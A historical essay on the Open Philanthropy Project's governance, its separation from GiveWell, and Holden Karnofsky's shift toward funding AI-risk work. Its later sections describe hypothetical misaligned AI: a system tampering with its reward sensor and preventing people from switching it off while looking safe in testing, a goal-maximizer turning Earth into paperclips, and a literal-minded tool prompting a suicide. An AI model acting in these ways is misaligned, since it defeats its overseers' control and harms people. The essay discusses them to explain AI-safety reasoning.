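# The Open Philanthropy Project under GiveWell and Good Ventures, 2014–2017: its leaders and its turn to AI risk

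## How GiveWell and Good Ventures ran the project together, and why they separated

The Open Philanthropy Project was a joint effort of two American organizations to find and fund the causes where a large donor's money would do the most good. GiveWell, a non-profit that evaluates charities, housed the project. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, supplied most of the money. The partners had worked together since 2011, adopted the project's name in August 2014, and turned it into a separate company in June 2017. By then its causes included criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity, and it had made the risks of advanced AI a major priority.

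### From GiveWell Labs to a shared name

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007. Both had been hedge-fund analysts, according to the press profile *Facebook Fortune*. GiveWell publishes a short list of charities with strong evidence behind their work, most of them serving the world's poor, for donors of any size. Because it never knew whether a recommendation would bring a charity $1,000 or $1 million, it could recommend only charities able to use almost any amount well. It had also ruled out whole fields in advance, based on guesses about where it would find the best charities. *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky 2011) proposed a new arm of GiveWell that would avoid both limits by considering giving of any kind in any field. It would have about a quarter of GiveWell's research time and at least $1 million that donors had already pledged.

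Large donors were part of the reason for GiveWell Labs. A few days later, Karnofsky (2011) explained in *Why GiveWell Labs?* that most of the money GiveWell moved came from them, and that people who gave more than $1 million a year usually wanted to pay for whole projects. GiveWell's list therefore suited them badly. Karnofsky also hoped for "low-touch" funding, in which GiveWell would find people with ideas and give them money without needing to become expert in any one field, but by 2015 the project was hiring experts.

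Tuna and Moskovitz were donors of this sort, since they planned to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes. Moskovitz had co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, which he ran. Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, worked on their giving full time. She joined GiveWell's board in April 2011. That December, she announced in *Guest post from Cari Tuna* $500,000 for the Against Malaria Foundation and $250,000 for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, GiveWell's two top picks.

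Tuna spent about a year talking to other philanthropists and advisers before concluding that GiveWell's values were the closest to those of Good Ventures. In June 2012 the two organizations agreed to "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped. Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, described a partnership rather than a merger, in which the two organizations kept a common list of priorities and divided the work by consensus. If they could not agree, each decided how to use its own money. He acknowledged that the arrangement was unusual and that this might be because it was a bad idea.

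In a paper prepared for its board in August 2012, GiveWell denied that its new funder had pulled it away from its original method. It wrote that its staff no longer expected to find enough outstanding opportunities among charities of "proven" cost-effectiveness, but that they had been considering project funding since February 2011, two months before Tuna joined the board. The dates are consistent with the denial, though the account is GiveWell's own.

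GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project on 20 August 2014. "Open" meant both open to any cause and open about the work. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, explained that the partners wanted a name that belonged to neither of them, and that GiveWell wanted some distance from work that looked less and less like its own. The new project was "only a brand", with a logo and a website. Everyone working on it formally belonged to GiveWell or Good Ventures, as Good Ventures' *Introducing the Open Philanthropy Project* also made clear. The two organizations shared an office. Good Ventures held the lease and donated GiveWell's share of the space, according to GiveWell's policy on the arrangement (GiveWell, 2016).

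### Who led, and how a grant moved

Karnofsky ran the project as executive director, and Tuna was its president. Moskovitz was a funder and partner who also had a company to run. Hassenfeld, co-executive director of GiveWell with Karnofsky, worked mainly on GiveWell's charity list and gave the project perhaps 10–20% of his time. Shayna Strom came from the White House in June 2014 to direct the US policy work, and Alexander Berger investigated causes in the same area (Karnofsky 2014, *Update on Open Philanthropy Project*). By September 2015 Berger was leading the policy work. At the start of 2015 only six people, including Karnofsky and Tuna, spent more than half their time on the project.

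In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Helen Toner, who managed the grant process, described its steps. A staff member, usually the program officer for the field, found an opportunity or heard of one. After a few basic questions about cost, timing, risks and other funders, that person asked colleagues for permission to express "strong interest", so that no applicant would do a lot of work for a grant the project did not want to make. The details came next, followed by a final sign-off. The project wrote its own summaries of grants instead of asking grantees for long applications. According to the republished text, the final sign-off came from senior program staff or members of the leadership team. The older copy on the Open Philanthropy website states that every recommendation needed sign-off from both Tuna and Karnofsky.

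When Open Philanthropy wrote that it had "made" a grant, it had strictly speaking only recommended one. In the early years Good Ventures usually paid, on GiveWell's advice. From mid-2015 most of the money came from a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity. Donors to such a fund may suggest grants but cannot order them. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page names Tuna and Moskovitz as the fund's main source of money. In practice two people made the decisions, one of whom was giving away her own family's fortune.

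Over time, Karnofsky and Tuna both wanted to make fewer decisions themselves. By March 2017 they had a "50/40/10" rule for each program officer's grants. They had to understand and support the case for at least 50% of the portfolio. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The officer could spend the last 10% without meeting either condition, subject to basic checks for risk to the organization.

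### Choosing causes, then hiring people

The project judged a cause by its importance (how many individuals it affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much progress more money could bring). The project's successor, Coefficient Giving (2025), still uses these criteria and has published a worked example on lead poisoning.

| Test | How lead poisoning scored |
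| --- | --- |
| Importance | About 1 million deaths a year, similar to tuberculosis or malaria, plus cognitive harm in people who survive |
| Neglectedness | $10–15 million a year from philanthropy before a new fund opened in 2024, under 1% of the funding for tuberculosis or malaria |
| Tractability | Several cheap successes; in Bangladesh, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30% after the food safety authority acted on lead in turmeric |

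Lead is relatively easy to score because people can count deaths and measure the lead in blood. Even so, its tractability score is less certain than the other two, since it rests on a few successes. Most of the causes the project looked at in 2014 and 2015 were harder to score. Macroeconomic stabilization policy, for instance, attracted Karnofsky because it was very important and so esoteric that, he believed, other funders neglected parts of it. But whether a grant could change anything there was a matter of judgment.

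Karnofsky (2016) explained the project's willingness to bet on judgment in *Hits-based giving*, an essay Open Philanthropy published that April. The project would support work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. He compared two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. He counted them as equally good because each would prevent 500 deaths in expectation. He then argued that real philanthropy would often favor the gamble. A few past successes, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research before the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill, seemed large enough to make up for many failures. Donors can also back ideas that governments and companies cannot, because they don't answer to voters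 or shareholders.

A hits-based funder had to give up much of what GiveWell stood for. It does not insist on strong evidence, defer to expert opinion, expect to justify every grant convincingly in writing, or put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. Karnofsky used himself as an example of the last point. He was friends, and shared a house, with people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and a rule that friends must recuse themselves would have deprived him of some of the advice he valued most. He proposed safeguards, such as telling decision-makers about relevant ties and seeking out staff who had none.

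The historical argument is weaker than it looks. Karnofsky conceded that it might suffer from survivorship bias, but replied that he had drawn his examples from a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists. That reply addresses the number of donors, but the argument depends on how many projects failed for each one that succeeded, and he did not have that figure. He had also picked the examples for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good. His method did include asking how much damage a misguided project could do, which matters a lot for a funder seeking large effects.

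A theory like this makes the choice of staff unusually important. The project had planned to commit to a few causes in 2014, each with a dedicated employee and $5–30 million a year, but it missed that goal. The following March, Karnofsky (2015) reported in *Open Philanthropy Project* that the leaders had decided to keep a longer list of promising causes and wait for a strong person or grant to appear in one of them. From the end of January 2015, they spent most of their effort looking for people to hire and grants to make.

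Chloe Cockburn was the first cause-specific program officer the project hired. She had been advocacy and policy counsel for the American Civil Liberties Union's campaign to end mass incarceration, according to GiveWell's *Incoming Program Officer for criminal justice reform* (2015). She started at the end of August and was mainly responsible for recommending at least $5 million a year in grants. GiveWell's *The process of hiring our first cause-specific Program Officer* (2015) calls her appointment a higher-stakes decision than any grant the project had made. Over six years, the program made hundreds of grants worth more than $130 million, according to Robinson and Berger's *Our criminal justice reform program is now an independent organization* (2021). Lewis Bollard joined in the autumn of 2015 to lead work on farm animals. Karnofsky, in *Incoming Program Officer*, introduced him as a policy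 adviser to the head of the Humane Society of the United States.

Other plans fell behind schedule. In September 2015, *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (Karnofsky, 2015) reported that the project was still looking for a biosecurity specialist and was very unlikely to meet the year's goals for scientific research. Still, the team roughly doubled in a year. Karnofsky planned for the new staff to make grants in 2016, with at least $10 million each for criminal justice, farm animals and biosecurity (*Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, 2016). He also hoped to separate the project from GiveWell by the end of that year.

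### The case for separation

The leaders had long expected the separation. Karnofsky called the 2014 renaming a step toward possibly having two organizations, and by March 2015 he thought a separate one was "highly likely" in the long run. The dispute over the 2017 grant to the AI laboratory OpenAI cannot explain the split, because the leaders intended it long before the grant.

Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, argued that if the two groups had met for the first time that year, they would not have chosen to merge. They used different criteria, and by 2016 most staff worked on one side or the other. The GiveWell name confused some grantees, who assumed that the project wanted as much evidence as GiveWell did. Karnofsky also did not want the project's much more debatable bets to damage GiveWell's reputation for thorough and fairly uncontroversial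 work. GiveWell likewise said that the separation preserved its mission and made its brand clearer. Both accounts come from parties to the separation, but the record of the preceding three years supports them.

Three of GiveWell's directors had a stake in the outcome. All three would help manage the new company, and Tuna would also fund it, Karnofsky would work for it, and Hassenfeld would consult for it. GiveWell kept them out of the discussions and votes. A sub-committee of four others (Tim Ogden, Rob Reich, Jake Gibson and Phil Steinmeyer) negotiated the terms with help from outside lawyers and a valuation firm, and on 25 April 2017 the directors without conflicts approved them unanimously. The sale closed on 31 May and the new arrangement took effect on 1 June.

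The company paid GiveWell $2.65 million for the project's assets, including its intellectual property. Good Ventures separately recommended a $2,453,548 grant to GiveWell to reflect the project's operating costs in its last eight months there. Fifteen employees, including Karnofsky, moved to the company, and Hassenfeld became GiveWell's sole executive director. The company's board of managers consisted of Tuna, Moskovitz, Karnofsky, Hassenfeld and Berger. They pledged that any profit in the first three years would go to GiveWell's top charities, although they expected none.

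The split separated the two organizations' brands, budgets and legal duties, but little changed day to day. They kept sharing an office under a lease that ran to March 2019, and about nine GiveWell employees besides Hassenfeld kept doing some work for the company. Tuna and Karnofsky stayed on GiveWell's board. GiveWell (2017), a page last updated in December 2025, still lists Tuna on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld on the board of the company's successor.

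### What the company form gave up

The project became a limited liability company (LLC) rather than a non-profit. As a private foundation, it could have taken tax-deductible contributions toward its running costs, but Karnofsky and his colleagues preferred the greater freedom an LLC gave them to spend staff time on opportunities outside ordinary charities. They already had some of this freedom inside GiveWell, where they had recommended an investment in Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based meat, and support for a housing advocacy group whose donors get no tax deduction. The LLC's clearest addition was the freedom to work on politics, where Karnofsky could imagine recommending money for district attorney candidates who favored criminal justice reform. The tax cost was modest, since the great bulk of the grants would still go to charities through a foundation or a donor-advised fund and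 keep their deductions.

The company also stopped filing the annual tax forms required of non-profits. The organizations that paid the grants still had to file theirs, so the public mainly lost information about the company's own finances. In place of these filings, Karnofsky promised to keep blogging about major decisions, publishing notes of conversations and writing up many of the grants, including any doubts about them.

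*Inside Philanthropy*, in a 2016 item that Good Ventures reposted in *Recent press about our work*, praised Moskovitz and Tuna for explaining the thinking behind their grants. But nine months before the separation, *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky 2016) announced that staff had already stopped writing in detail about every grant. Explanations had come to take a lot of time (two posts on AI risk took Karnofsky more than 70 hours) and brought little useful criticism. In controversial fields they could also help a grantee's opponents. In August 2017, two months after the separation, the organization stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the groups it funded. The following March, *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (Davis 2018) described a rethink of the early assumption that staff would publish an in-depth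 review of how each grant had performed.

This retreat began while the project was still part of a public charity, so the LLC did not cause it. Tax forms would not have prevented it either, because they report money, not reasons. But what outsiders could learn about the reasons now depended entirely on a policy that the managers could change whenever they liked, and the August 2017 change removed information readers needed to judge a conflict of interest.

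The company later went by Open Philanthropy, and on 18 November 2025 it became Coefficient Giving, with Berger as chief executive (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Karnofsky left in April 2024 and now works at the AI company Anthropic. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* profile, he helps design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary commitments on managing the risks of its models.

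## Karnofsky's case against funding AI-risk work, and what changed his mind

Karnofsky now helps an AI company manage the dangers of its models, but in 2012 he told donors not to support the main charity working on such dangers. He first heard about AI risk in 2007, the year he and Hassenfeld started GiveWell. He heard about it from admirers of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI-risk research group called the Singularity Institute until 2013.

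They worried about the value alignment problem, which is how to make a powerful AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates it with an AI that manages a factory, has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and turns the Earth into paperclips. Such a machine might predict people's objections accurately and still do the damage, because its goal is wrong. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) that designers who train a machine with rewards still have to define its goal, because they have to define what earns a reward.

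In a June 2010 blog post (GiveWell, 2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he did not think the Institute was a good place for a donor's money.

### The 2012 post

Once GiveWell had started GiveWell Labs, which could consider any kind of giving, it no longer had its usual reason for not evaluating the Singularity Institute. In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong, a forum popular with the Institute's supporters. GiveWell supported the decision not to recommend the Institute, but the arguments were Karnofsky's own.

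The Institute thought that someone might build an AI far more intelligent than humans within 20 to 100 years, and that it would probably act to maximize some fixed measure of success. The Institute wanted to work out a "Friendly" measure in advance, one compatible with what humans want. Karnofsky thought this plan was dangerous even if carried out well. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the design and found nothing wrong, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. There could be a mistake in the values, in their translation into mathematics or in the AI's model of the world, and nobody would have tested any of this on a working system. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would not matter, perhaps because more specialized AI would have transformed the world first.

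Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky 2012) that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those capable people would miss something. The question was fair, since Karnofsky had admitted that he had no tight argument for the first figure and gave no calculation for the second.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's main alternative was to build advanced AI as a "tool" rather than an "agent". Both use the available data to calculate which action would best achieve some goal. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool reports it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which compares routes, shows the best one and leaves the driver to decide. Nearly all existing software worked as a tool or easily could, so Karnofsky thought this should be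 the default picture of advanced AI. A very capable tool might even help people design a safe agent. The Institute had published practically nothing about this option. He concluded that if its work had any effect at all, it would increase the danger by encouraging people to build agents.

Yudkowsky replied that a "tool" AI sounded safe only when described in plain English. No machine can examine every possible plan, so it needs some method of choosing which plans to look at, and that method shapes what it recommends. It also has to explain its recommendations, but no human can check the full reasoning of even a chess computer, which searches billions of positions before moving a pawn. If the designers tell the machine to produce explanations people understand, they give it a goal that involves people's minds. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter, in which a patient asks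 for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky therefore concluded that building a safe tool would require much the same specialists as building a safe agent, so the Institute's work would not be wasted. He also denied that the Institute had been negligent, because leading AI researchers had proposed many supposedly obvious solutions and a tool AI was not among them. He added that most software already acts without human approval. Cars adjust their own stability control, for example, and trading programs place orders in microseconds.

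Karnofsky responded by proposing a program based on AIXI, a mathematical specification of an ideal agent. The program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it and answer questions about it, but would have no means of carrying it out. People would study the output and adjust the program until the policy looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI can only pursue goals defined over its own sensory data, so nobody could ask it to improve the outside world, and that nobody would know how to read its internal models. This is a strong objection to using AIXI but a weaker one to the general idea of having a person review a plan before it is carried out, although that review offers little protection if the plan is too complicated to judge.

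A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* came closest to anticipating what happened next, describing how programs that answered questions reliably would routinely get the power to act. Developers moved beyond tools, and today's leading models work as agents.

### The organization and the long odds

In the rest of the 2012 post, Karnofsky considered whether the Institute was any good. He thought claims this important, if well argued, should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but from their talks he judged that both disagreed with the Institute. He had heard of a better endorsement the year before. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the Institute, quoted a Google AI developer who had told a conference that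 people building AI should listen to Yudkowsky. But this was one remark, and Karnofsky wanted clear support for the Institute's specific arguments.

He also found no measurable goals for which the Institute could be held accountable. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational but had few achievements to support that belief. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the Institute, which had a budget of $541,080.

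The Institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and agreed that the complaints about past competence were generally correct. In the comments, he recalled that when he phoned the Institute's advisers after his appointment, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organization and had known it. Karnofsky counted Muehlhauser's candor as a significant point in the Institute's favor and promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorized replies.

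Some supporters argued that even if the Institute was weak, the stakes were so high that a tiny chance of success justified a donation. Karnofsky called this a form of "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades you to hand over your money by promising an enormous reward. Such reasoning can justify paying anyone who promises a large enough reward. Institute leaders Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar had also rejected the argument, so his criticism here applied to some of the donors and not to the Institute itself.

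Karnofsky still considered reducing the risk of human extinction a fairly promising field for philanthropy. He advised donors committed to this cause to set money aside for future organizations rather than fund the Institute merely because nobody else was doing the work.

### Why were the experts silent?

Karnofsky explained his change of mind four years later, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Looking back, he called the lack of expert endorsements the most important fact he had about MIRI. He had assumed that any important topic has experts, that MIRI's staff were not the experts on this topic, and that the real experts had strong counterarguments they were not bothering to state. His best guess at those counterarguments was the distinction between tools and agents.

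This is mostly Karnofsky's later account of himself, and the 2012 post has a different emphasis. It puts the objections to the theory first and lists the missing endorsements among several organizational failings. He may have noticed only later how much he had been relying on the experts' silence. By 2014, however, he was clearly investigating it. He wrote in September 2015 that the inquiry had begun with the question of why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments.

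The answer matters because an outsider has good reason to defer to experts who considered the case for AI risk and rejected it, but the silence of experts who never considered it is not evidence either way.

Karnofsky first began to change his mind because of what people in AI told him about their colleagues. He met more of these people after moving to San Francisco in 2013, and got the impression that their colleagues mostly had no interest in MIRI's concerns, or feared looking unserious, without necessarily having concrete reasons to dismiss the risk. Nobody recorded those conversations, but Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of an October 2013 meeting to which he brought two AI researchers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. These two, at least, had engaged with MIRI's ideas and had quite specific objections to some of them. Steinhardt was not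 convinced that engineers had to build in safety from the ground up. Amodei doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because it contained perceptual systems that nobody could fully interpret. Their objections were about how to make AI safe rather than whether anyone needed to.

GiveWell's formal inquiry began in January 2014. Between February and April, Berger interviewed three senior computer scientists, two of them with Steinhardt. Tom Mitchell, chair of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, was the closest to the expert Karnofsky had imagined. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he thought that advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, and that researchers had little incentive to build a system that threatened society. But he also saw little focused discussion of the question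 and believed his colleagues should give it at least some thought.

In GiveWell's notes, Russell gave three reasons for the field's silence: the topic sounded a little like science fiction, researchers tended to hear warnings as attacks on their work, and nobody had a rigorous framework for studying it. He also drew a distinction much like Karnofsky's, between agents and "theorem-provers" that only judge whether statements are true, and considered the theorem-provers less risky but still dangerous. The third interviewee, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, instead described the field as concerned about risks to society (GiveWell, *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014*, 2014).

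The three interviews are a small sample and disagree about how worried the field was, but they suggest that some experts thought it was too early to worry. Russell recalled that a panel of the main American AI association had also found the technology too distant to be a present concern. This is a real counterargument, but a weaker one than Karnofsky had expected, because it is about when to start. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the cause report that came out of the inquiry, reasonably replied that many researchers in a recent survey gave a 10% chance that machines able to do most human jobs would exist within ten years, and that a field of safety research might take years to build.

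In June 2014 Karnofsky wrote that his current guess was that AI researchers had neglected the risk, rather than dismissed it with justified confidence. He was therefore already leaning that way before the reception of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* later that year, which he remembers as the most dramatic change in his view. He had skimmed the book before its release and thought it made MIRI's case more clearly and carefully than MIRI had. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Russell agreed in print that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky's friends in AI gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, and he saw no researcher use his distinction between tools and agents against it. A failed prediction is usually good evidence, but this one is weaker because he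 reconstructed it afterward.

Karnofsky also had technical reasons to doubt the distinction between tools and agents. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and it seemed to him that this might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. A good tool also has to show how it reached its conclusions, and modern machine learning made that very hard to see. He did not give up the idea altogether, and the August 2015 cause report still called it plausible that advanced tools would come before advanced agents.

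The last big piece of evidence came from a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. It was run by the Future of Life Institute, a largely volunteer organization led by the MIT professor Max Tegmark. GiveWell had paused most of its inquiry to wait for the conference, and it sent Steinhardt and Howie Lempel. An open letter that followed called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. Karnofsky recognized that the letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom, but reports from the conference persuaded him that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist.

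GiveWell treated the letter less carefully. It reasoned in its cause report that if the signatories meant to support research on losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, GiveWell argued, they had signed without thinking about the question, which was also a reason to "err on the side of being concerned". The second argument goes too far, because experts who haven't thought about a danger give no reassurance, but their inattention doesn't make it more likely.

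The better evidence in the report is GiveWell's search for sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for. GiveWell approached senior computer scientists and read the replies to Bostrom in an online discussion at Edge.org. It found the arguments largely unconvincing, since many of the critics attacked the idea of conscious machines with hostile emotions and ignored the problem of a badly specified goal. However, the people judging the arguments had already been leaning toward concern for a year.

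In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016), Karnofsky concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on AI risk, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought more about it than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. That may well have been true, but it left a funder relying heavily on the people who had warned of the risk.

### The effective altruists, and his friends

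Many of those people belonged to the effective altruism movement. In Open Philanthropy's longer document, Karnofsky described his early impression of the part of the movement that had brought him the case for AI risk. He had found its members interesting but hard to work with, and thought they had accomplished little and were too ready to draw bizarre conclusions from a few pages of logic.

By 2016 he called the movement the closest thing the project had to a peer group. Several causes its members favored, including farm animal welfare and biosecurity, had scored well on the project's tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability. He had also found that staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford mostly expected to argue for chances of "at least 1%" or "at least 10%", rather than rely on tiny probabilities. Open Philanthropy's *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky,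 and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014) records one conversation, from January 2014, that helped persuade him of this.

Reading history also softened a more general belief Karnofsky had held in 2012, that complex plans usually fail unless people can try them, see what happens and adjust. He was struck by how often thinkers such as Jeremy Bentham, who argued early for women's rights and the abolition of slavery, had used plain reasoning to reach conclusions that looked right centuries later. He admitted that he had not kept good records of this reading. The evidence is suggestive at best, since thinkers who turned out to be wrong are more likely to be forgotten.

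Karnofsky himself raised the objection that new friends had changed his mind. He answered that his social circle had been a factor, but a relatively minor one. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to the project from Bostrom's institute and was much closer to the movement. His other housemates were sympathetic but not deeply involved, and he had plenty of contact with the rest of the community through work but little socially.

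People are poor judges of such influences, so the acknowledgments in the 2012 post are useful. Karnofsky thanked Beckstead, Amodei and Tuna there for comments on the draft. He therefore knew at least two of the relevant people while he was still a skeptic, and they had not yet converted him. But by August 2015 Muehlhauser, who had answered the 2012 post on MIRI's behalf, was a research analyst at GiveWell, and the cause report cited his personal collection of replies to critics and endorsed much of it. The account is also somewhat circular, because Karnofsky trusted the movement more for having been early on AI risk and took AI risk more seriously partly because he trusted the movement. He acknowledged that the changes had driven one another.

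None of this shows that Karnofsky was wrong, but one man's change of opinion had large consequences. He called his move from skeptic to advocate a major factor in the project's decision to take on AI risk, and he defended the link between its leaders' personal views and its priorities.

### Had Elon Musk's money filled the gap?

By early 2015 Karnofsky was convinced that AI risk was important, but no longer sure that it was neglected. Elon Musk had just given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. MIRI and Bostrom's institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, so this was a lot of new money for a small field. Karnofsky worried that whatever had convinced him had convinced other donors at the same time. In March the project reported that it did not know how to think about the cause's "crowdedness" and would watch what the Future of Life Institute funded.

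More than 300 applicants answered the Institute's call for proposals, asking for nearly $100 million, about ten times what Musk had given. That figure overstates the funding gap, because applicants ask for what they would like and some of the proposals were surely weak. The project therefore investigated the grants program closely before deciding whether to add to it. It did not know in advance how large a grant it might recommend, and settled on about $1.2 million.

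In the six months before Karnofsky's September 2015 update, the project's first priority had been to hire a biosecurity specialist, with AI risk among several topics in second place. Staff had instead spent a large amount of time on a grant well below the $5 million that the project counted as a "big bet". He wrote in the update that he thought they could have spent less time on the grant, still recommended it, and made more progress on the biosecurity search.

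In the same update, Open Philanthropy raised the priority of AI risk. Earlier in the year, the field had seemed to offer too little work for a full-time employee. Now interest and projects were growing so quickly that it might need one, and Open Philanthropy had begun working with a contractor, Daniel Dewey, to survey the field in more depth.

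## The 2016 case for making AI risk a priority, and the people behind it

During 2015, while Dewey surveyed the field, Karnofsky came to think that AI might transform the world sooner than he had assumed. He argued publicly for acting on this view in two posts in May 2016. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explained what kind of AI he had in mind and when it might arrive. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* argued that the dangers were great enough, and other donors scarce enough, to justify a bigger commitment than the project was making to any other cause that year.

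### What he meant by transformative AI

Karnofsky roughly defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition, which any one of the following would satisfy:

- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing another technology that becomes the main driver of such a change.
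- AI systems that could do most of the world's full-time jobs as they existed in 2016, or jobs earning more than half of the world's wages, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its core that itself becomes the main driver of such a change.

He thought AI meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one too, though neither strictly implied the other. Under either definition, AI could count as transformative without being conscious or matching people at everything, so a system that only did science could qualify. This mattered to his forecast because it left many routes to transformative AI.

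Karnofsky described the chance of transformative AI within 20 years as "at least 10% with moderate robustness" and "at least 1% with high robustness". "Robustness" was his confidence that more research would support a figure. He believed the chance was at least 10%, and was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would arrive at 10% or more and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more.

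In 2012 he had rejected appeals to tiny chances of enormous payoffs, but he argued that this case was different because his inquiry could have produced a lower number. For example, he would have put the chance below 10% if his advisers had found more obstacles. He put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years at 5% or less.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

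Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm, for instance by improving medical diagnosis and making cars safer. But he thought transformative AI could cause a global catastrophe in two ways. Misuse risk is the danger that authoritarians, terrorists or others seeking power use it, or the technologies it makes possible, for bad ends. Accident risk is the danger that a capable system pursues a goal its makers did not intend.

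Karnofsky illustrated accident risk with a system that the AI company DeepMind had trained to play Atari games by rewarding it for a high score. A much more capable system in the real world might find that it could maximize its reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward and by stopping people from switching it off. It might not find this solution until it was quite sophisticated, so it could look safe in testing and go wrong later. He had the impression that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, since he expected people to take precautions, but he worried that institutions racing to deploy AI would take too few. He gave less priority to job losses, which he thought would come gradually and do less extreme damage.

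Even after discounting for a 10% chance, Karnofsky considered the stakes higher than those of any US policy cause the project had taken on. He also considered the cause highly neglected. Only a few organizations worked on the risks, most of them had ties to effective altruism, and few of their people had much experience in mainstream AI research. Musk, the main earlier donor, was concentrating on OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. He acknowledged that the big AI laboratories might eventually do all the necessary work themselves.

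Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He had believed that transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and that methods would change so much by then that earlier safety research would be useless. The 20-year estimate weakened that argument. Researchers had also described problems to him that looked worth studying right away, such as how an AI system could learn what people value or notice that its surroundings had changed. Even if the research led nowhere, funding it would increase the number of technically trained people thinking about the risks.

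Karnofsky was much warier of policy work. He thought government regulation of AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even harmful, because it could slow systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research abroad or underground. He feared that people paid to think about misuse would have an incentive to attract attention, making premature regulation more likely. But media attention had already made such regulation a real possibility, so he was interested in funding institutions that could give credible advice, even if they advised governments to leave AI alone for the foreseeable future.

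Karnofsky proposed committing mainly senior staff time, which was scarcer than money at the project. Few grants were ready to make, and he wanted to prepare for later ones. Consistent with this, his *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* reported about $11 million in grants on AI risk in 2016, compared with about $15 million for farm animals, $20 million for criminal justice reform and $21 million for biosecurity. In April 2016, he had expected the plan to have "major opportunity costs", but a year later he wrote that the project had not needed to cut any other top-priority work. He could not yet point to any tangible impact from the AI program.

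### Where the 10% came from

Karnofsky put little weight on expert surveys and computing trends, both of which Muehlhauser had studied for the project. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) wrote that only one survey avoided some serious sampling problems. In that survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited living AI scientists when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2024 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance.

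Karnofsky suspected that most of the scientists had answered without much thought. Muehlhauser noticed in a chart of past predictions that the typical forecast date had moved about one year later every calendar year. He suggested that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may name a date 10 to 50 years away.

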